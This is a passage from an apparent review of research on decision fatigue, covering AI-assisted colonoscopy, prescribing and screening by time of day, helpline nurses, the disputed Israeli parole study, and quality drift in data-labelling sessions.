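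Pooling the results for the AI systems hides a difference between them. With polyp marking alone, detection still fell from 25.3% to 14.7%. Lu and colleagues count this as no significant decline (p = 0.08), but the drop was larger in percentage points than it was without AI. With the system that monitored withdrawal, the rate stayed near 20%, and with both systems together it rose from 27.8% to 35.4%. This suggests that endoscopists were rushing or skipping parts of the colon late in a session. Polyp marking cannot fix that, because the system can only mark polyps that appear on the screen.

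Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, found what looks like the opposite result in Montreal. They compared the first three procedures in an endoscopist's day with the fourth to seventh, across 1,700 colonoscopies. Without AI, adenoma detection was steady, at 39.4% in the earlier procedures and 40.9% in the later ones. With AI that marked polyps, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

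The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest, since detection with polyp marking alone fell by about ten percentage points later on in both. They differ mainly in the results for endoscopists without AI, whose detection rate fell sharply in Wuhan but not at all in Montreal. The Wuhan endoscopists also started from a much lower rate, and in one of the two trials they had only one to three years' experience.

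Huang and colleagues suggest that endoscopists in Montreal tired of the alerts and responded to them less as the day went on. This is plausible because the systems also flag things that are not polyps. In *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, which included about 3,000 patients, only the system with fewer false alerts significantly improved detection. But that comparison does not show that people respond less to alerts after several procedures.

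The fading benefit in Montreal could also be due to chance. AI raised detection by 10.5 points early in the day and lowered it by one point later, but the margin of error on that 11.5-point difference is about 12 points, judging from the published confidence intervals. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reported no such fading in a trial elsewhere, where AI increased detection by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after. To establish alert fatigue, researchers would need to record whether endoscopists ignore correct alerts more often at the end of the day.

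## Clinic and helpline records of prescribing, screening and referral

A woman being screened for breast cancer either has it or does not, but many medical decisions are matters of judgment. When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a cough or explains why it wouldn't help, the record seldom shows whether that was the right choice for the patient. Researchers who study these decisions therefore look for a drift toward the option that takes less effort.

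### Antibiotics, opioids and screening orders

Researchers usually treat prescribing an antibiotic as the easy option because, as *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* explains, it pleases the patient and shortens the visit. Linder and colleagues examined whether doctors in Boston-area practices prescribed antibiotics more often as their half-day sessions went on. Patient Care Online's *Antibiotic Prescriptions for ARIs More Likely at Day’s End* reports their early results from 31,838 visits for respiratory infections. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 60.3% of visits in the last hour of a session and 57.6% of earlier visits. For conditions that do not call for antibiotics, such as acute bronchitis, the rates were 50.6% and 47.6%. Prescribing rose by a similar amount for conditions that can justify antibiotics, such as pneumonia.

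A 2014 analysis covered 21,867 visits. According to Fox News, doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe an antibiotic in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. For conditions that should not need an antibiotic, they prescribed one about 30% of the time at 1 p.m. and close to 35% later.

Prescribing also rose over the day in a larger set of records. HealthExec's *How ‘decision fatigue’ may lead physicians to prescribe more antibiotics* describes how athenahealth, a company that sells software to medical practices, analyzed more than 175,000 visits. Doctors were 13% more likely to prescribe by the 13th appointment of the day and 19% more likely by the 24th.

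*Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) covers 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American primary care doctors. All the patients had a new painful condition and no recorded opioid prescription in the previous year. Doctors prescribed an opioid at 4.0% of the first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of the 19th to 21st. If the rate had stayed at its early level, they would have written 4,459 fewer prescriptions, or about one in seven of the total.

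Screening orders fell by much more in absolute terms. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) covered 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, with 19,254 women due for breast screening and 33,468 people due for colorectal screening. Doctors ordered mammograms for 63.7% of eligible women seen at 8 a.m., 48.7% at 11 a.m., 56.2% at noon and about 47.8% from 4 p.m. An earlier study by the same team found a similar decline in flu vaccination.

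The table compares early and late rates. The antibiotic figures come from Neprash and Barnett's summary of Linder's 2014 results for infections that sometimes or never need antibiotics.

| Decision | Early | Late | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed | 40% | 48% | +8 | +20% |
| Opioid prescribed | 4.0% | 5.3% | +1.3 | +33% |
| Flu vaccine given | 44% | 32% | −12 | −27% |
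| Mammogram ordered | 63.7% | 47.8% | −15.9 | −25% |
| Colorectal test ordered | 36.5% | 23.4% | −13.1 | −36% |

Opioid prescribing had one of the largest relative changes but by far the smallest absolute change, because doctors rarely prescribed opioids to these patients at any hour.

The noon rise in mammogram orders, which could suggest recovery after a break, mostly disappeared when Hsiang and colleagues adjusted for patient differences and compared each doctor only with themselves. At 11 a.m., the odds of a mammogram order were 0.55 times those at 8 a.m., and at noon they were 0.60 times. For colorectal tests, the same ratio fell from 0.64 at 11 a.m. to 0.56 at noon.

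Decision fatigue explains all these changes only if writing a prescription is the easy option in some cases and leaving out a test is the easy option in others. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they let decision fatigue fit many different results. Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021), in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 doctors and found that 16 ordered fewer tests per patient in the last hour. Only four doctors showed a significant difference individually, and one of those four increased from 15 tests per patient to 22. Fatigue could explain both the decreases and the increase, since a tired doctor might leave out tests to save effort or order a long list to avoid deciding which ones are needed.

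### Hurry, different patients and postponed tasks

Doctors often run late, and a late doctor may take shortcuts without being tired. Neprash and Barnett could check this because their records showed each appointment's scheduled and actual start times. Among appointments at the same hour of the day, doctors prescribed opioids at 4.4% of those that began less than ten minutes late and 5.2% of those that began at least an hour late. Hurry could therefore explain some of the rise in prescribing over the day. However, a doctor who is an hour behind has probably also had a harder day, so this comparison does not completely separate hurry from fatigue.

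*The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* found that Minnesota patients with acute pain who were new to opioids received them less often in 15-minute appointments than in longer ones. This complicates the explanation that time pressure increases prescribing. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but clinics may still have given shorter appointments to people with simpler problems.

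Patients also differ by time of day. In Neprash and Barnett's data, 30.1% of patients in the first six appointments had no chronic condition, compared with 37.2% from the 13th onward. The researchers adjusted for this and included only appointments booked more than 48 hours ahead, which should exclude most people with sudden severe pain. As the day went on, prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen stayed at about 14%, and referrals for physical therapy at about 7%. This makes it less likely that late patients needed more treatment of every kind. But the records did not include the severity of pain, and a patient in worse pain might get an opioid instead of a milder drug.

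Busy days are another possible cause of the rise. A doctor has a 19th appointment only on a busy day, so late appointments all come from busy days, while early ones also come from quieter days. Neprash and Barnett compared each doctor's appointments with one another, but not within the same day. However, every day in their data had at least ten appointments, so busy days cannot explain the first half of the rise, which brought the prescribing rate to 4.7% by the seventh to ninth appointments.

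In Linder's data, prescribing rose within both the morning and the afternoon sessions. Clinics fitting in sicker patients at the end of each session could produce that pattern, but a steady change in patients from morning to evening would not.

Doctors can also put off screening until the next visit, which would do little harm if they remembered to order it then. Hsiang and colleagues tested this by checking whether patients completed the screening within a year. Of the women seen at 8 a.m., 33.2% completed breast screening, compared with 17.8% of those seen at 5 p.m. Completion of colorectal screening fell from 28.0% to 17.8%. Later visits did not make up for all the missing orders, but they may have made up for some, since the adjusted odds of completing colorectal screening fell by 3% for each hour of the day, while the odds of ordering it fell by 6%.

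The completion figures don't show whether the doctor or the patient was responsible. Patients who can see a doctor only after work may be in a hurry to leave, turn down a test, and find it hard to take time off for one later. Patients' recorded characteristics were similar throughout the day, but they did not include working hours.

### Scottish nurses and the time since a break

Nurses on a medical helpline have no appointments to run late for and cannot choose which patient comes next. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues used records from a study of stress among nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's national helpline, between 2008 and 2010. They analysed 3,948 calls to 150 nurses, each followed for two shifts.

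Allan and colleagues classed a decision as conservative if the nurse arranged for the caller to see or speak to another health professional within 12 hours. They considered this safer and easier, because the nurse could hand over responsibility and did not have to explain how callers could look after themselves. Nurses made that choice in 77.9% of calls. The researchers counted any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break.

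The odds of a nurse making a conservative decision rose by 20.5% with each hour since the last break. Nurses worked for an average of 2.14 hours between breaks, over which the odds would rise by 49%. In the researchers' model, this would increase the share of callers given a conservative decision from 75.4% to 82.0%. Hours since the start of the shift made no difference, which suggests that breaks fully restored the nurses' earlier pattern of decisions.

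The analysis adjusted for the hour of the day, but the researchers had no data on what callers said. They could not tell whether the later referrals were less appropriate, or whether the later callers were sicker.

The way NHS 24 handled busy periods could have produced the same pattern. When demand was high, the service put urgent calls through first and had nurses ring the less urgent callers back later. Allan and colleagues left those return calls out of the analysis, so the remaining calls from busy periods would have been unusually urgent. Nurses also had fewer 15-minute gaps at those times, so more of these urgent calls would have come long after a break. Adjusting for the hour of the day would account for the usual daily changes in demand but not for an unexpectedly busy evening.

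### Swedish nurses at the end and start of a shift

Andersson and colleagues obtained records of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses at Sweden's 1177 helpline. Their main tests used samples of 2,779 to 9,648 calls, chosen to make the comparison between tired and rested nurses as fair as possible.

The comparison of overlapping shifts used 9,648 calls. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for those on the afternoon shift. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 of a standard deviation higher, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.10. They were also slightly more likely to choose their own most common rating for that type of call, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

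Another comparison used runs of at least five calls on each side of a break of 8 to 40 minutes, with no more than five minutes between calls within a run. Ratings were 0.04 of a standard deviation lower before the break than after it (range 0.10 lower to 0.02 higher), the opposite of the prediction. Nurses were also slightly less likely to choose their usual rating before the break than after it.

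The team aimed to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, equivalent to about 50% higher odds. This was half the effect found in an earlier study of orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day and 20% of the last. In simulations, an effect of the target size produced conclusive evidence at least 88% of the time in every test. The Scottish study could reliably detect an effect of about the same size. Judging from its margin of error, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 19% an hour, close to the 20.5% it reported.

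Andersson and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. In every test, the results were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. The figure of 22 comes from the urgency ratings during the shift overlap and overstates the evidence. To calculate it, the researchers had to specify how large an effect fatigue might have. Under their assumptions, changes of ten points were plausible, although the scale runs only from 0 to 4. The fatigue hypothesis therefore predicted small changes poorly, including the observed rise of 0.07 points. If effects of around the team's target size are assumed instead, a rough recalculation leaves the evidence for and against nearly even. The study is good evidence against a moderate effect, but a small one remains possible.

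### What preregistration changed

*Communications Psychology* accepted the Swedish plan in May 2024, before the researchers had access to the new data. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that they had originally predicted that tired nurses would use both the highest and the lowest urgency ratings more often. They had also made predictions about call length and how often nurses consulted a colleague. Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study, and Mona Maier reviewed the plan together and pointed out that some predictions contradicted each other. The team cut the predictions to two and treated call length and consultation as exploratory. Allan and Maier also suggested the 40-minute upper limit for breaks, in place of 60 minutes.

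Without a fixed plan, Andersson and colleagues could easily have reported decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight, but the mix of medical problems also changes over the day. A researcher could also have presented either of two differences in call length as fatigue. In their supplement, Andersson and colleagues report that calls were about 15 seconds shorter for nurses near the end of a shift than for those starting one, and about 16 seconds longer before a break than after it.

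The null result was unsurprising, however, because the team had already tried the same comparisons on 203,100 earlier calls and found no effect. Preregistration stopped them from changing the analysis after seeing the new results, but they chose the comparisons knowing what similar data had shown.

### How far the two helplines disagree

The comparison of overlapping shifts does not contradict the Scottish result. Most of the Swedish nurses near the end of a shift would have had lunch and at least one other break, and Allan and colleagues also found no effect of time since the start of a shift. Only the Swedish comparison before and after breaks directly tests the Scottish claim, and it included just 77 nurses.

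The comparison between calls before and after a break was also weaker than it seems. If a nurse took only five calls between two breaks, the average time since the last break would be no longer for those calls than for the five after the next break. If calls before a break typically came 45 minutes further into a stretch of work than calls after it, the Scottish rate would predict a difference of roughly 0.08 standard deviations. That is still above the Swedish upper limit of 0.02, so the results probably conflict, but less sharply than the difference in sample size suggests.

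Scottish calls lasted 15 minutes on average, about twice as long as Swedish ones, and may have been more tiring. Allan and colleagues counted referrals within 12 hours as their outcome, while the Swedish team used a five-level rating. Neither study randomly assigned breaks, so nurses or their managers may have timed them around the work.

Preference annotation resembles helpline work more than clinic work, because annotators also take items as they come and usually have nobody waiting in person. A labelling platform could repeat the Swedish comparison by sending items at random to annotators who started work at different hours. It could also record actual breaks, which both helpline studies had to infer from gaps between calls.

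### The wider medical literature

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases and found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative studies. The others were eight expert discussions, a review and a qualitative study. Of the quantitative tests of decision fatigue, 45% found a significant effect. These covered diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment.

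If nothing changed over a working day, only about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, assuming researchers reported them all. The 45% figure therefore suggests that medical decisions often change with time or workload, but hurry and differences between patients could cause such changes as well as fatigue. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so the 55% of tests without a significant effect are not all evidence against fatigue. Counting significant results also does not show how large the effect is.

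Maier and colleagues assessed the studies with standard quality checklists and concluded that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. Andersson and colleagues make a similar complaint. Allan, who co-wrote the review with Maier, and Andersson's group reported opposite results on the two helplines, but they agree that the field needs clearer definitions and measures.

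## Court records and the dispute over the Israeli parole study

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel, where prisoners can ask for early release after serving two-thirds of their sentence. A judge decides, with advice from experts such as a criminologist and a social worker. In 2011, researchers reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. People call this the "hungry judge" effect, although the researchers did not claim that hunger caused it.

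### The 2011 study

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges who had an average of more than 22 years' experience. The judges made the rulings on 50 days over ten months, and sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Most of the rulings were on parole itself, and the rest were on changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment, such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

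The judge decided when to take two food breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. The morning snack, a sandwich and fruit at about ten o'clock, lasted 38 minutes on average, and lunch lasted 57. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after each break.

The near-zero figure is based on few cases, because only the longest sessions reached the latest positions, so Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph. When they plotted only 80% of cases, the fall was about 45 percentage points. A comparison that depends less on the longest sessions also shows a fall. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no previous imprisonment, judges granted 52% to 63% of requests in the first three cases of a session and 9% to 27% in the last three, depending on how long the men had served.

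Judges rejected 64% of requests overall, but nearly half of those rejections were postponements, with a later review set on average about a month away. Counting a postponement as a rejection makes sense in a test of whether judges drift toward the status quo, since the prisoner stays in prison either way. But postponing a hard case is a milder decision than denying the request.

The analysis compared each judge's rulings with one another and adjusted for the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan, sex, and whether the prisoner was Jewish or Arab. It also adjusted for the share of favourable rulings earlier in the day, in case judges had a daily quota of releases. A quota should make releases less likely after a high share of favourable rulings, but they were more likely.

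### What the researchers claimed about cause

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then default to leaving a prisoner's situation unchanged. They cited an earlier study in which German car buyers accepted the manufacturer's default options more often later in a series of choices. Refusing a request also seemed to take less work, as unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average and had written verdicts averaging 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable ones.

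Danziger and colleagues were more careful about food than most retellings of their study suggest. Every break included a meal, and they wrote that they could not tell whether eating or resting made the difference. They also had no measure of the judges' mood or mental resources. When they included both minutes elapsed and cases heard in one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. They took this as a hint that making decisions is more tiring than the passing of time, but the evidence is weak because the two measures were correlated at 0.72. They relied on the theory of ego depletion, which later did badly in large replications.

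### Whether weaker cases came last

If prisoners with weaker cases tended to come later, refusals would rise even if the judges were not tired. Danziger and colleagues argued that this pattern was unlikely because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Lawyers waited in a room where they could not see the hearings, and judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. In surveys, none of 23 lawyers said a case's position influenced the ruling, and 15 of 16 board members thought it made no difference.

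Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this account the same year. They interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, those prisoners accounted for about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The two researchers also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first.

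The absence of lawyers can explain only part of the fall. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late prisoner did, these success rates would produce a drop of 20 points, far short of 65.

The original team replied that the decline persisted after they adjusted for legal representation, that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and that lawyers with several clients were too few to affect the result. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds this inconclusive because the team had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days and did not report how much the decline shrank when they adjusted for representation.

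Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) answered some of these objections in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, for which they collected more records from the same setting, covering 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication. In 804 rulings on new parole requests, the share granted fell from about 60% early in a session to about 30% late in a session. After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between cases, the chance of parole fell by 1.4 percentage points with each later position in the session.

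Of the 12 characteristics Meier and colleagues checked, only legal representation varied clearly with a prisoner's position in the session. Later prisoners were again less likely to have a lawyer. The first three in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have one than the rest, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying these two differences gives about three points, so legal representation accounts for little of the decline in parole. The decline also appeared when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and adjusting for the prison of origin barely changed it.

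It is still uncertain what determined the order in which cases were heard. In the original study, the order is attributed to lawyers' arrival times, but only about 40% of prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said cases were grouped deliberately. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order randomly, and late prison vans could then have changed it. The records also omit some things a judge would have known, such as an expert's opinion of the prisoner's behaviour. If prisoners with worse reports tended to come later, adjusting for the recorded information might not remove the difference.

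### A judge who avoids starting long cases

A judge could produce a similar pattern without tiring. Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to postpone the cases that end in release.

Suppose favourable cases always take seven minutes and unfavourable ones five, and 36% of cases deserve a favourable ruling. In each of 100 sessions, the judge has six minutes left before the break and can guess from the thickness of the next file how long the case will take. In 36 sessions the next case is long, so the judge stops early and hears it first after the break. In the other 64, the judge hears a short case, refuses the request, and stops.

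All 64 of those last-minute rulings are refusals. After the break, 36 sessions open with a held-over case that ends in release. The other 64 open with an ordinary case, and 36% of those, or 23, also end in release. The judge therefore grants release in 59% of the first cases after a break and in none of the last-minute cases before it, despite deciding every case on its merits.

The example exaggerates the effect by leaving six minutes at the end of every session. Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order. Case times varied around the averages from the original study, and each session was limited to 60 minutes. With five minutes left, 46% of unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12% of favourable ones. Favourable cases would make up about 13% of those the judge could still hear, compared with 36% of all cases. The share of favourable rulings in the simulation started at about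 45% and fell close to zero.

He also simulated a judge who cannot predict how long a case will take and stops after the first one that exceeds the time limit. The simulated rulings showed no decline in favourable decisions when he analysed every case. A decline of about 15 points appeared when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original team had done, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before. The case that exceeds the limit is more likely to be a long, favourable one, so dropping cases from the end removes too many releases.

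| Rulings | Approximate fall within a session |
|---|---|
| Original data, 95% of cases | 65 points |
| Original data, 80% of cases | 45 points |
| Newer data, all cases | 30 points |
| Simulated judge who can foresee long cases | 45 points |
| Simulated judge without foresight, last 5% dropped | 15 points |

The original results after lunch fit this explanation better than gradual fatigue. Apart from a general decline over the day, the odds of a favourable ruling were about 18 times as high in the first case after lunch as from the fourth case onward. They were 2.4 times as high in the second case, and the third case had no clear advantage. If lunch had restored tired judges, the benefit should have lasted longer than two cases of about six minutes each.

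But the first two cases of the day also had better odds, and a judge is unlikely to hold cases over from the previous afternoon. Glöckner acknowledged this problem. He also acknowledged that his simulated judge started at 45% instead of 65%, and that his explanation cannot easily account for the decline when researchers measure it in minutes since the break instead of cases.

Meier and colleagues tested the time-management explanation on their newer records. If judges held long cases until after a break, the first cases of a session should have taken longer, but case length hardly changed with position. The decline became smaller but did not disappear when the researchers left out the first three or last three cases of each session. It also appeared when they measured minutes since the break instead of case position. Time management may therefore have exaggerated the original result, but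 it probably does not explain most of the newer one.

Labelling logs could lead to the same error. If preference annotators can see that the next pair of answers is long and leave it until after a break, their last labels before the break will come mostly from short pairs. A researcher could mistake the difference between these and earlier labels for fatigue.

### Whether the effect is too large

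A fall from 65% to 5% is a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The psychologist Daniel Lakens compared it with the height difference between young Dutch men and women. He dismissed the study because he thought no psychological mechanism could be that strong. If hunger affected people so much, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

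Glöckner allows that a morning of real hearings might be more tiring than a few minutes in a laboratory. Danziger and colleagues had also noted that the rate does not drop to zero in most sessions, and suggested that this could be why the judges never noticed the pattern. Even so, a difference of 1.96 is hard to attribute to fatigue. By the same conversion, the newer fall from 60% to 30% comes to about 0.7, which is still large. Andersson's team found no effect close to that size among the Swedish helpline nurses.

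Lakens's objection is a good reason to doubt that fatigue caused the whole decline, but it does not show that the decline was absent from the records. Differences between cases and the timing of breaks can add to any effect of fatigue.

### Evidence from other courts

Asylum judges showed the opposite pattern. Meier and colleagues describe a study by Plonsky and colleagues (2019) in which judges heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants. Five cases may be too few to tire a judge, so fatigue could still affect courts that hear 30. But the study shows that the order of cases can matter for other reasons. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that judges compare each applicant with the previous one, so a case would look stronger after a weak one.

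In the Israeli hearings, one release made another more likely. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) reanalysed the original data and found the same decline, but the link between releases did not fit their formal model, in which judges fall back on the status quo. They could not test whether tiredness, anger or hunger fitted better.

Research on fasting tests the effect of hunger more directly. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied roughly half a million criminal cases in Pakistan and India over about 50 years. The length of the daily Ramadan fast varies by year and place because Ramadan moves through the seasons and day length depends on latitude. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hungry judges are harsher. However, fasting is also a religious practice and may encourage mercy in a way that a delayed meal does not.

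Other researchers have studied how sleep, mood and heat affect judges. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) reported harsher sentences after the spring clock change, when people lose sleep. Other studies found harsher rulings after a judge's college football team lost and on hot days. These designs avoid the problem of case order because all of a day's cases are exposed to the same heat or lost sleep, but they do not measure decline within a session. Chatziathanasiou considers this research less reliable than work on judges' political ideology, and notes that the legal scholar Holger Spamann has published a rebuttal of the temperature finding.

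### The argument for algorithms in court

The parole study reached a wide audience through the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who edited the paper for the journal and described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. By October 2021 the paper had more than 1,400 citations. Many writers on law and technology use it to defend software such as COMPAS, which gives judges an estimate of the risk a defendant poses. In 2017, for example, the economist Jennifer Doleac argued that critics of biased algorithms overlook how biased people are, and cited judges' harsher rulings before lunch.

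Chatziathanasiou objects that this makes the existing system look so arbitrary that almost any replacement seems better. Software can disadvantage a group through factors that correlate with race, companies may keep its workings secret, and judges may trust it too much even after a warning. He argues that people cannot weigh those risks properly against a human failing that may not exist. He also worries about trust in the courts, since far-right politicians in Germany have cited the study to demand less funding for judges and harsher sentences.

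He goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner, whose simulations he relies on, claimed only a partial explanation of the findings, and the newer records show a decline that those simulations do not explain well. But his objection to the policy argument doesn't depend on that conclusion. If judges become harsher as a session goes on, a court could schedule more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest, with fewer risks than handing part of the decision to software.

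### Rulings without a right answer

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, the rulings would not show whether judges got worse at their job. A judge who grants 60% of requests early and 30% late has probably changed how strong a case for parole must be, but the late rulings might be too harsh or the early ones too lenient. To separate a change in criterion from a loss of discriminability, a researcher would need to know which prisoners should have gone free.

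Data on whether prisoners later returned to prison are a partial substitute. Meier and colleagues treated a prisoner's place in the queue as if it were random and estimated the effect of parole on prisoners whose release depended on that place. Parole lowered their chance of returning to prison by an estimated 64 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points to more than 100. On this evidence, late refusals were often mistakes, because release would have made these prisoners less likely to return to prison.

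The estimate of 64 points is suspiciously high, because only about half of the prisoners who served their full term returned to prison at all. The result could also arise if riskier prisoners tended to have later hearings. Judges would refuse them more often and they would return to prison more often, even if parole had no effect and judges never tired. Meier and colleagues calculated that hidden differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away their results. This is reassuring only if the recorded characteristics are a good guide to the hidden ones.

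In the Ramadan study, higher courts overturned fewer of the Muslim judges' rulings when the fast was longer, so the additional acquittals do not seem to have been careless. Norris (2018) found that judges with a high workload ruled less consistently. Inconsistent rulings treat similar people differently, even if they are no harsher on average.

An experiment could avoid the problem of case order. Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave real judges a fictitious case and controlled everything the judges knew about it. If researchers randomly assigned judges to decide the same set of cases either early or late in a session, they could attribute a difference in rulings to time on task. They would still need an agreed standard to say which group had ruled better.

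## Labelling platform logs: quality within a session

Labelling platforms often hand out items in random order and give the same item to several people, who reach it at different points in their sessions. A change in judgments over the day is therefore less likely than in court records to come from a change in the cases. But annotators usually decide when to stop, so the people still working in the third hour may differ from those who stopped earlier.

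### From timestamps to sessions

A typical labelling log records who labelled each item, what label they gave and when they submitted it. Researchers have to infer how long each item took and where sessions begin and end. The gap between two labels includes the time spent on the second item and any pause before it, so a gap of 90 seconds could mean careful reading or a short break. Researchers differ in how long a pause they allow within a session. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, allowed an hour in their study of people who label search results for Microsoft. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, allowed ten minutes in a study of image labelling.

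When the log of one task shows a gap, the judge may have been labelling something else rather than resting. Microsoft's labelling platform hosts nearly 3,000 tasks, and Thomas and colleagues found that more than half of its judges worked on more than one within any twelve-minute window. A judge who returns to a task after an hour could therefore be more tired than before.

### Search-result judges at Microsoft Bing

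Microsoft pays people to score web pages so that it can tell whether a change to its search engine, Bing, has improved the results. In the task that Thomas and colleagues analysed, judges rated how well each page answered a query, from "bad" through "fair", "good" and "excellent" to "perfect". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 points between steps. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors kept checking their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little to gain from rushing.

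Scores rose by an average of 1.09 points with each hour of a session, equivalent to rating one page in 23 a step higher after an hour. The difference between consecutive scores shrank by 0.016 points per label. Each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Other cut-offs, from 30 minutes to several hours, led to much the same conclusions as the hour-long one.

Thomas and colleagues also estimated that scores rose by 0.013 points per label. If that is the same rise measured differently, judges were scoring about 84 pages an hour, or one every 43 seconds. By the end of the first hour, they would have been spending about 13 seconds less on each page, or roughly a quarter less. These figures are rough because the estimates come from separate analyses, but they suggest that speed changed much more noticeably than scores did.

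The drift in scores is also small compared with the differences between judges. After allowing for position in the session, the middle half of judges still spanned 13 points. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points, so a drift of one point an hour could mislead Microsoft if one version's pages tended to come later in sessions, which random ordering prevents.

### Less checking or growing fluency

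Thomas and colleagues attribute the changes to mental fatigue. Judges had to check more than whether a page was on topic, for example whether its author had relevant expertise and whether it suited the searcher's location. A tired judge might skip these checks and assume that the page was adequate. The judge would then work faster, miss flaws that should have lowered the score, and see less difference between pages, which matches all three changes.

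Practice could also explain some of this evidence. A practised judge may find an author's credentials faster and apply the scale more consistently, so her labels would take less time and vary less without getting worse. The annotators who labelled manipulation in dialogues, for example, became faster while the quality of their labels stayed the same or improved.

Fluency explains the rise in scores less well, since a fluent judge should notice hidden flaws as readily as hidden merits. The judges were also already trained, so they had less to learn. But the higher scores could have been more accurate if judges began each session too harshly. The researchers also acknowledge that their interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

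Less checking is the more likely explanation, but the study cannot confirm it because it did not test whether late labels were less accurate. Microsoft's platform lets task owners include items with known answers, so a future study could compare judges' accuracy on these items early and late in a session. It could also measure judges' speed after a rest. Skill should mostly carry over to the next session, whereas a judge who has been skipping checks because she is tired should slow down again.

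### A U-shaped curve in image labelling

Liao and colleagues studied a much faster kind of work. A professional annotation company had 94 people look at small images cropped from street scenes filmed by cars and answer questions such as "Is the object in the crop a human being?" with "yes", "no" or "can't solve". Between five and twelve people answered each question, and the researchers treated the majority answer as the reference. After cleaning, the data included 1,035,491 responses from six days in January 2023. Responses took 0.9 seconds on average, and 4.2% of them disagreed with the majority.

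The researchers modelled how the odds of disagreement changed with the time someone had worked without a ten-minute gap. Their full model also accounted for the type of question, the day, how ambiguous each image was and how often each annotator usually disagreed. It gave odds ratios of 0.542 per hour and 1.212 per hour squared. After t hours, the odds of disagreement are therefore 0.542^t × 1.212^(t²) times the odds at the start.

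The first part of this formula lowers the odds at a constant rate, and the second raises them at an increasing rate. The odds are lowest when t equals −ln(0.542) divided by 2 × ln(1.212), or about 1.6 hours, and return to their starting level after twice that time, about 3.2 hours. The last column of the table shows what this would mean for an annotator who starts out disagreeing with the majority 5% of the time.

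| Hours worked | Odds relative to the start | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 3.3% |
| 1.6 | 0.61 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 4.5% |
| 3.2 | 1.01 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.87 | 9.0% |

Liao and colleagues describe this pattern as fatigue, but the early fall looks more like warming up, and it is better supported than the later rise. In the part of the study for which they report session lengths, the median session lasted only 41 minutes, so most sessions ended long before the low point and the later rise depends on a small number of long ones.

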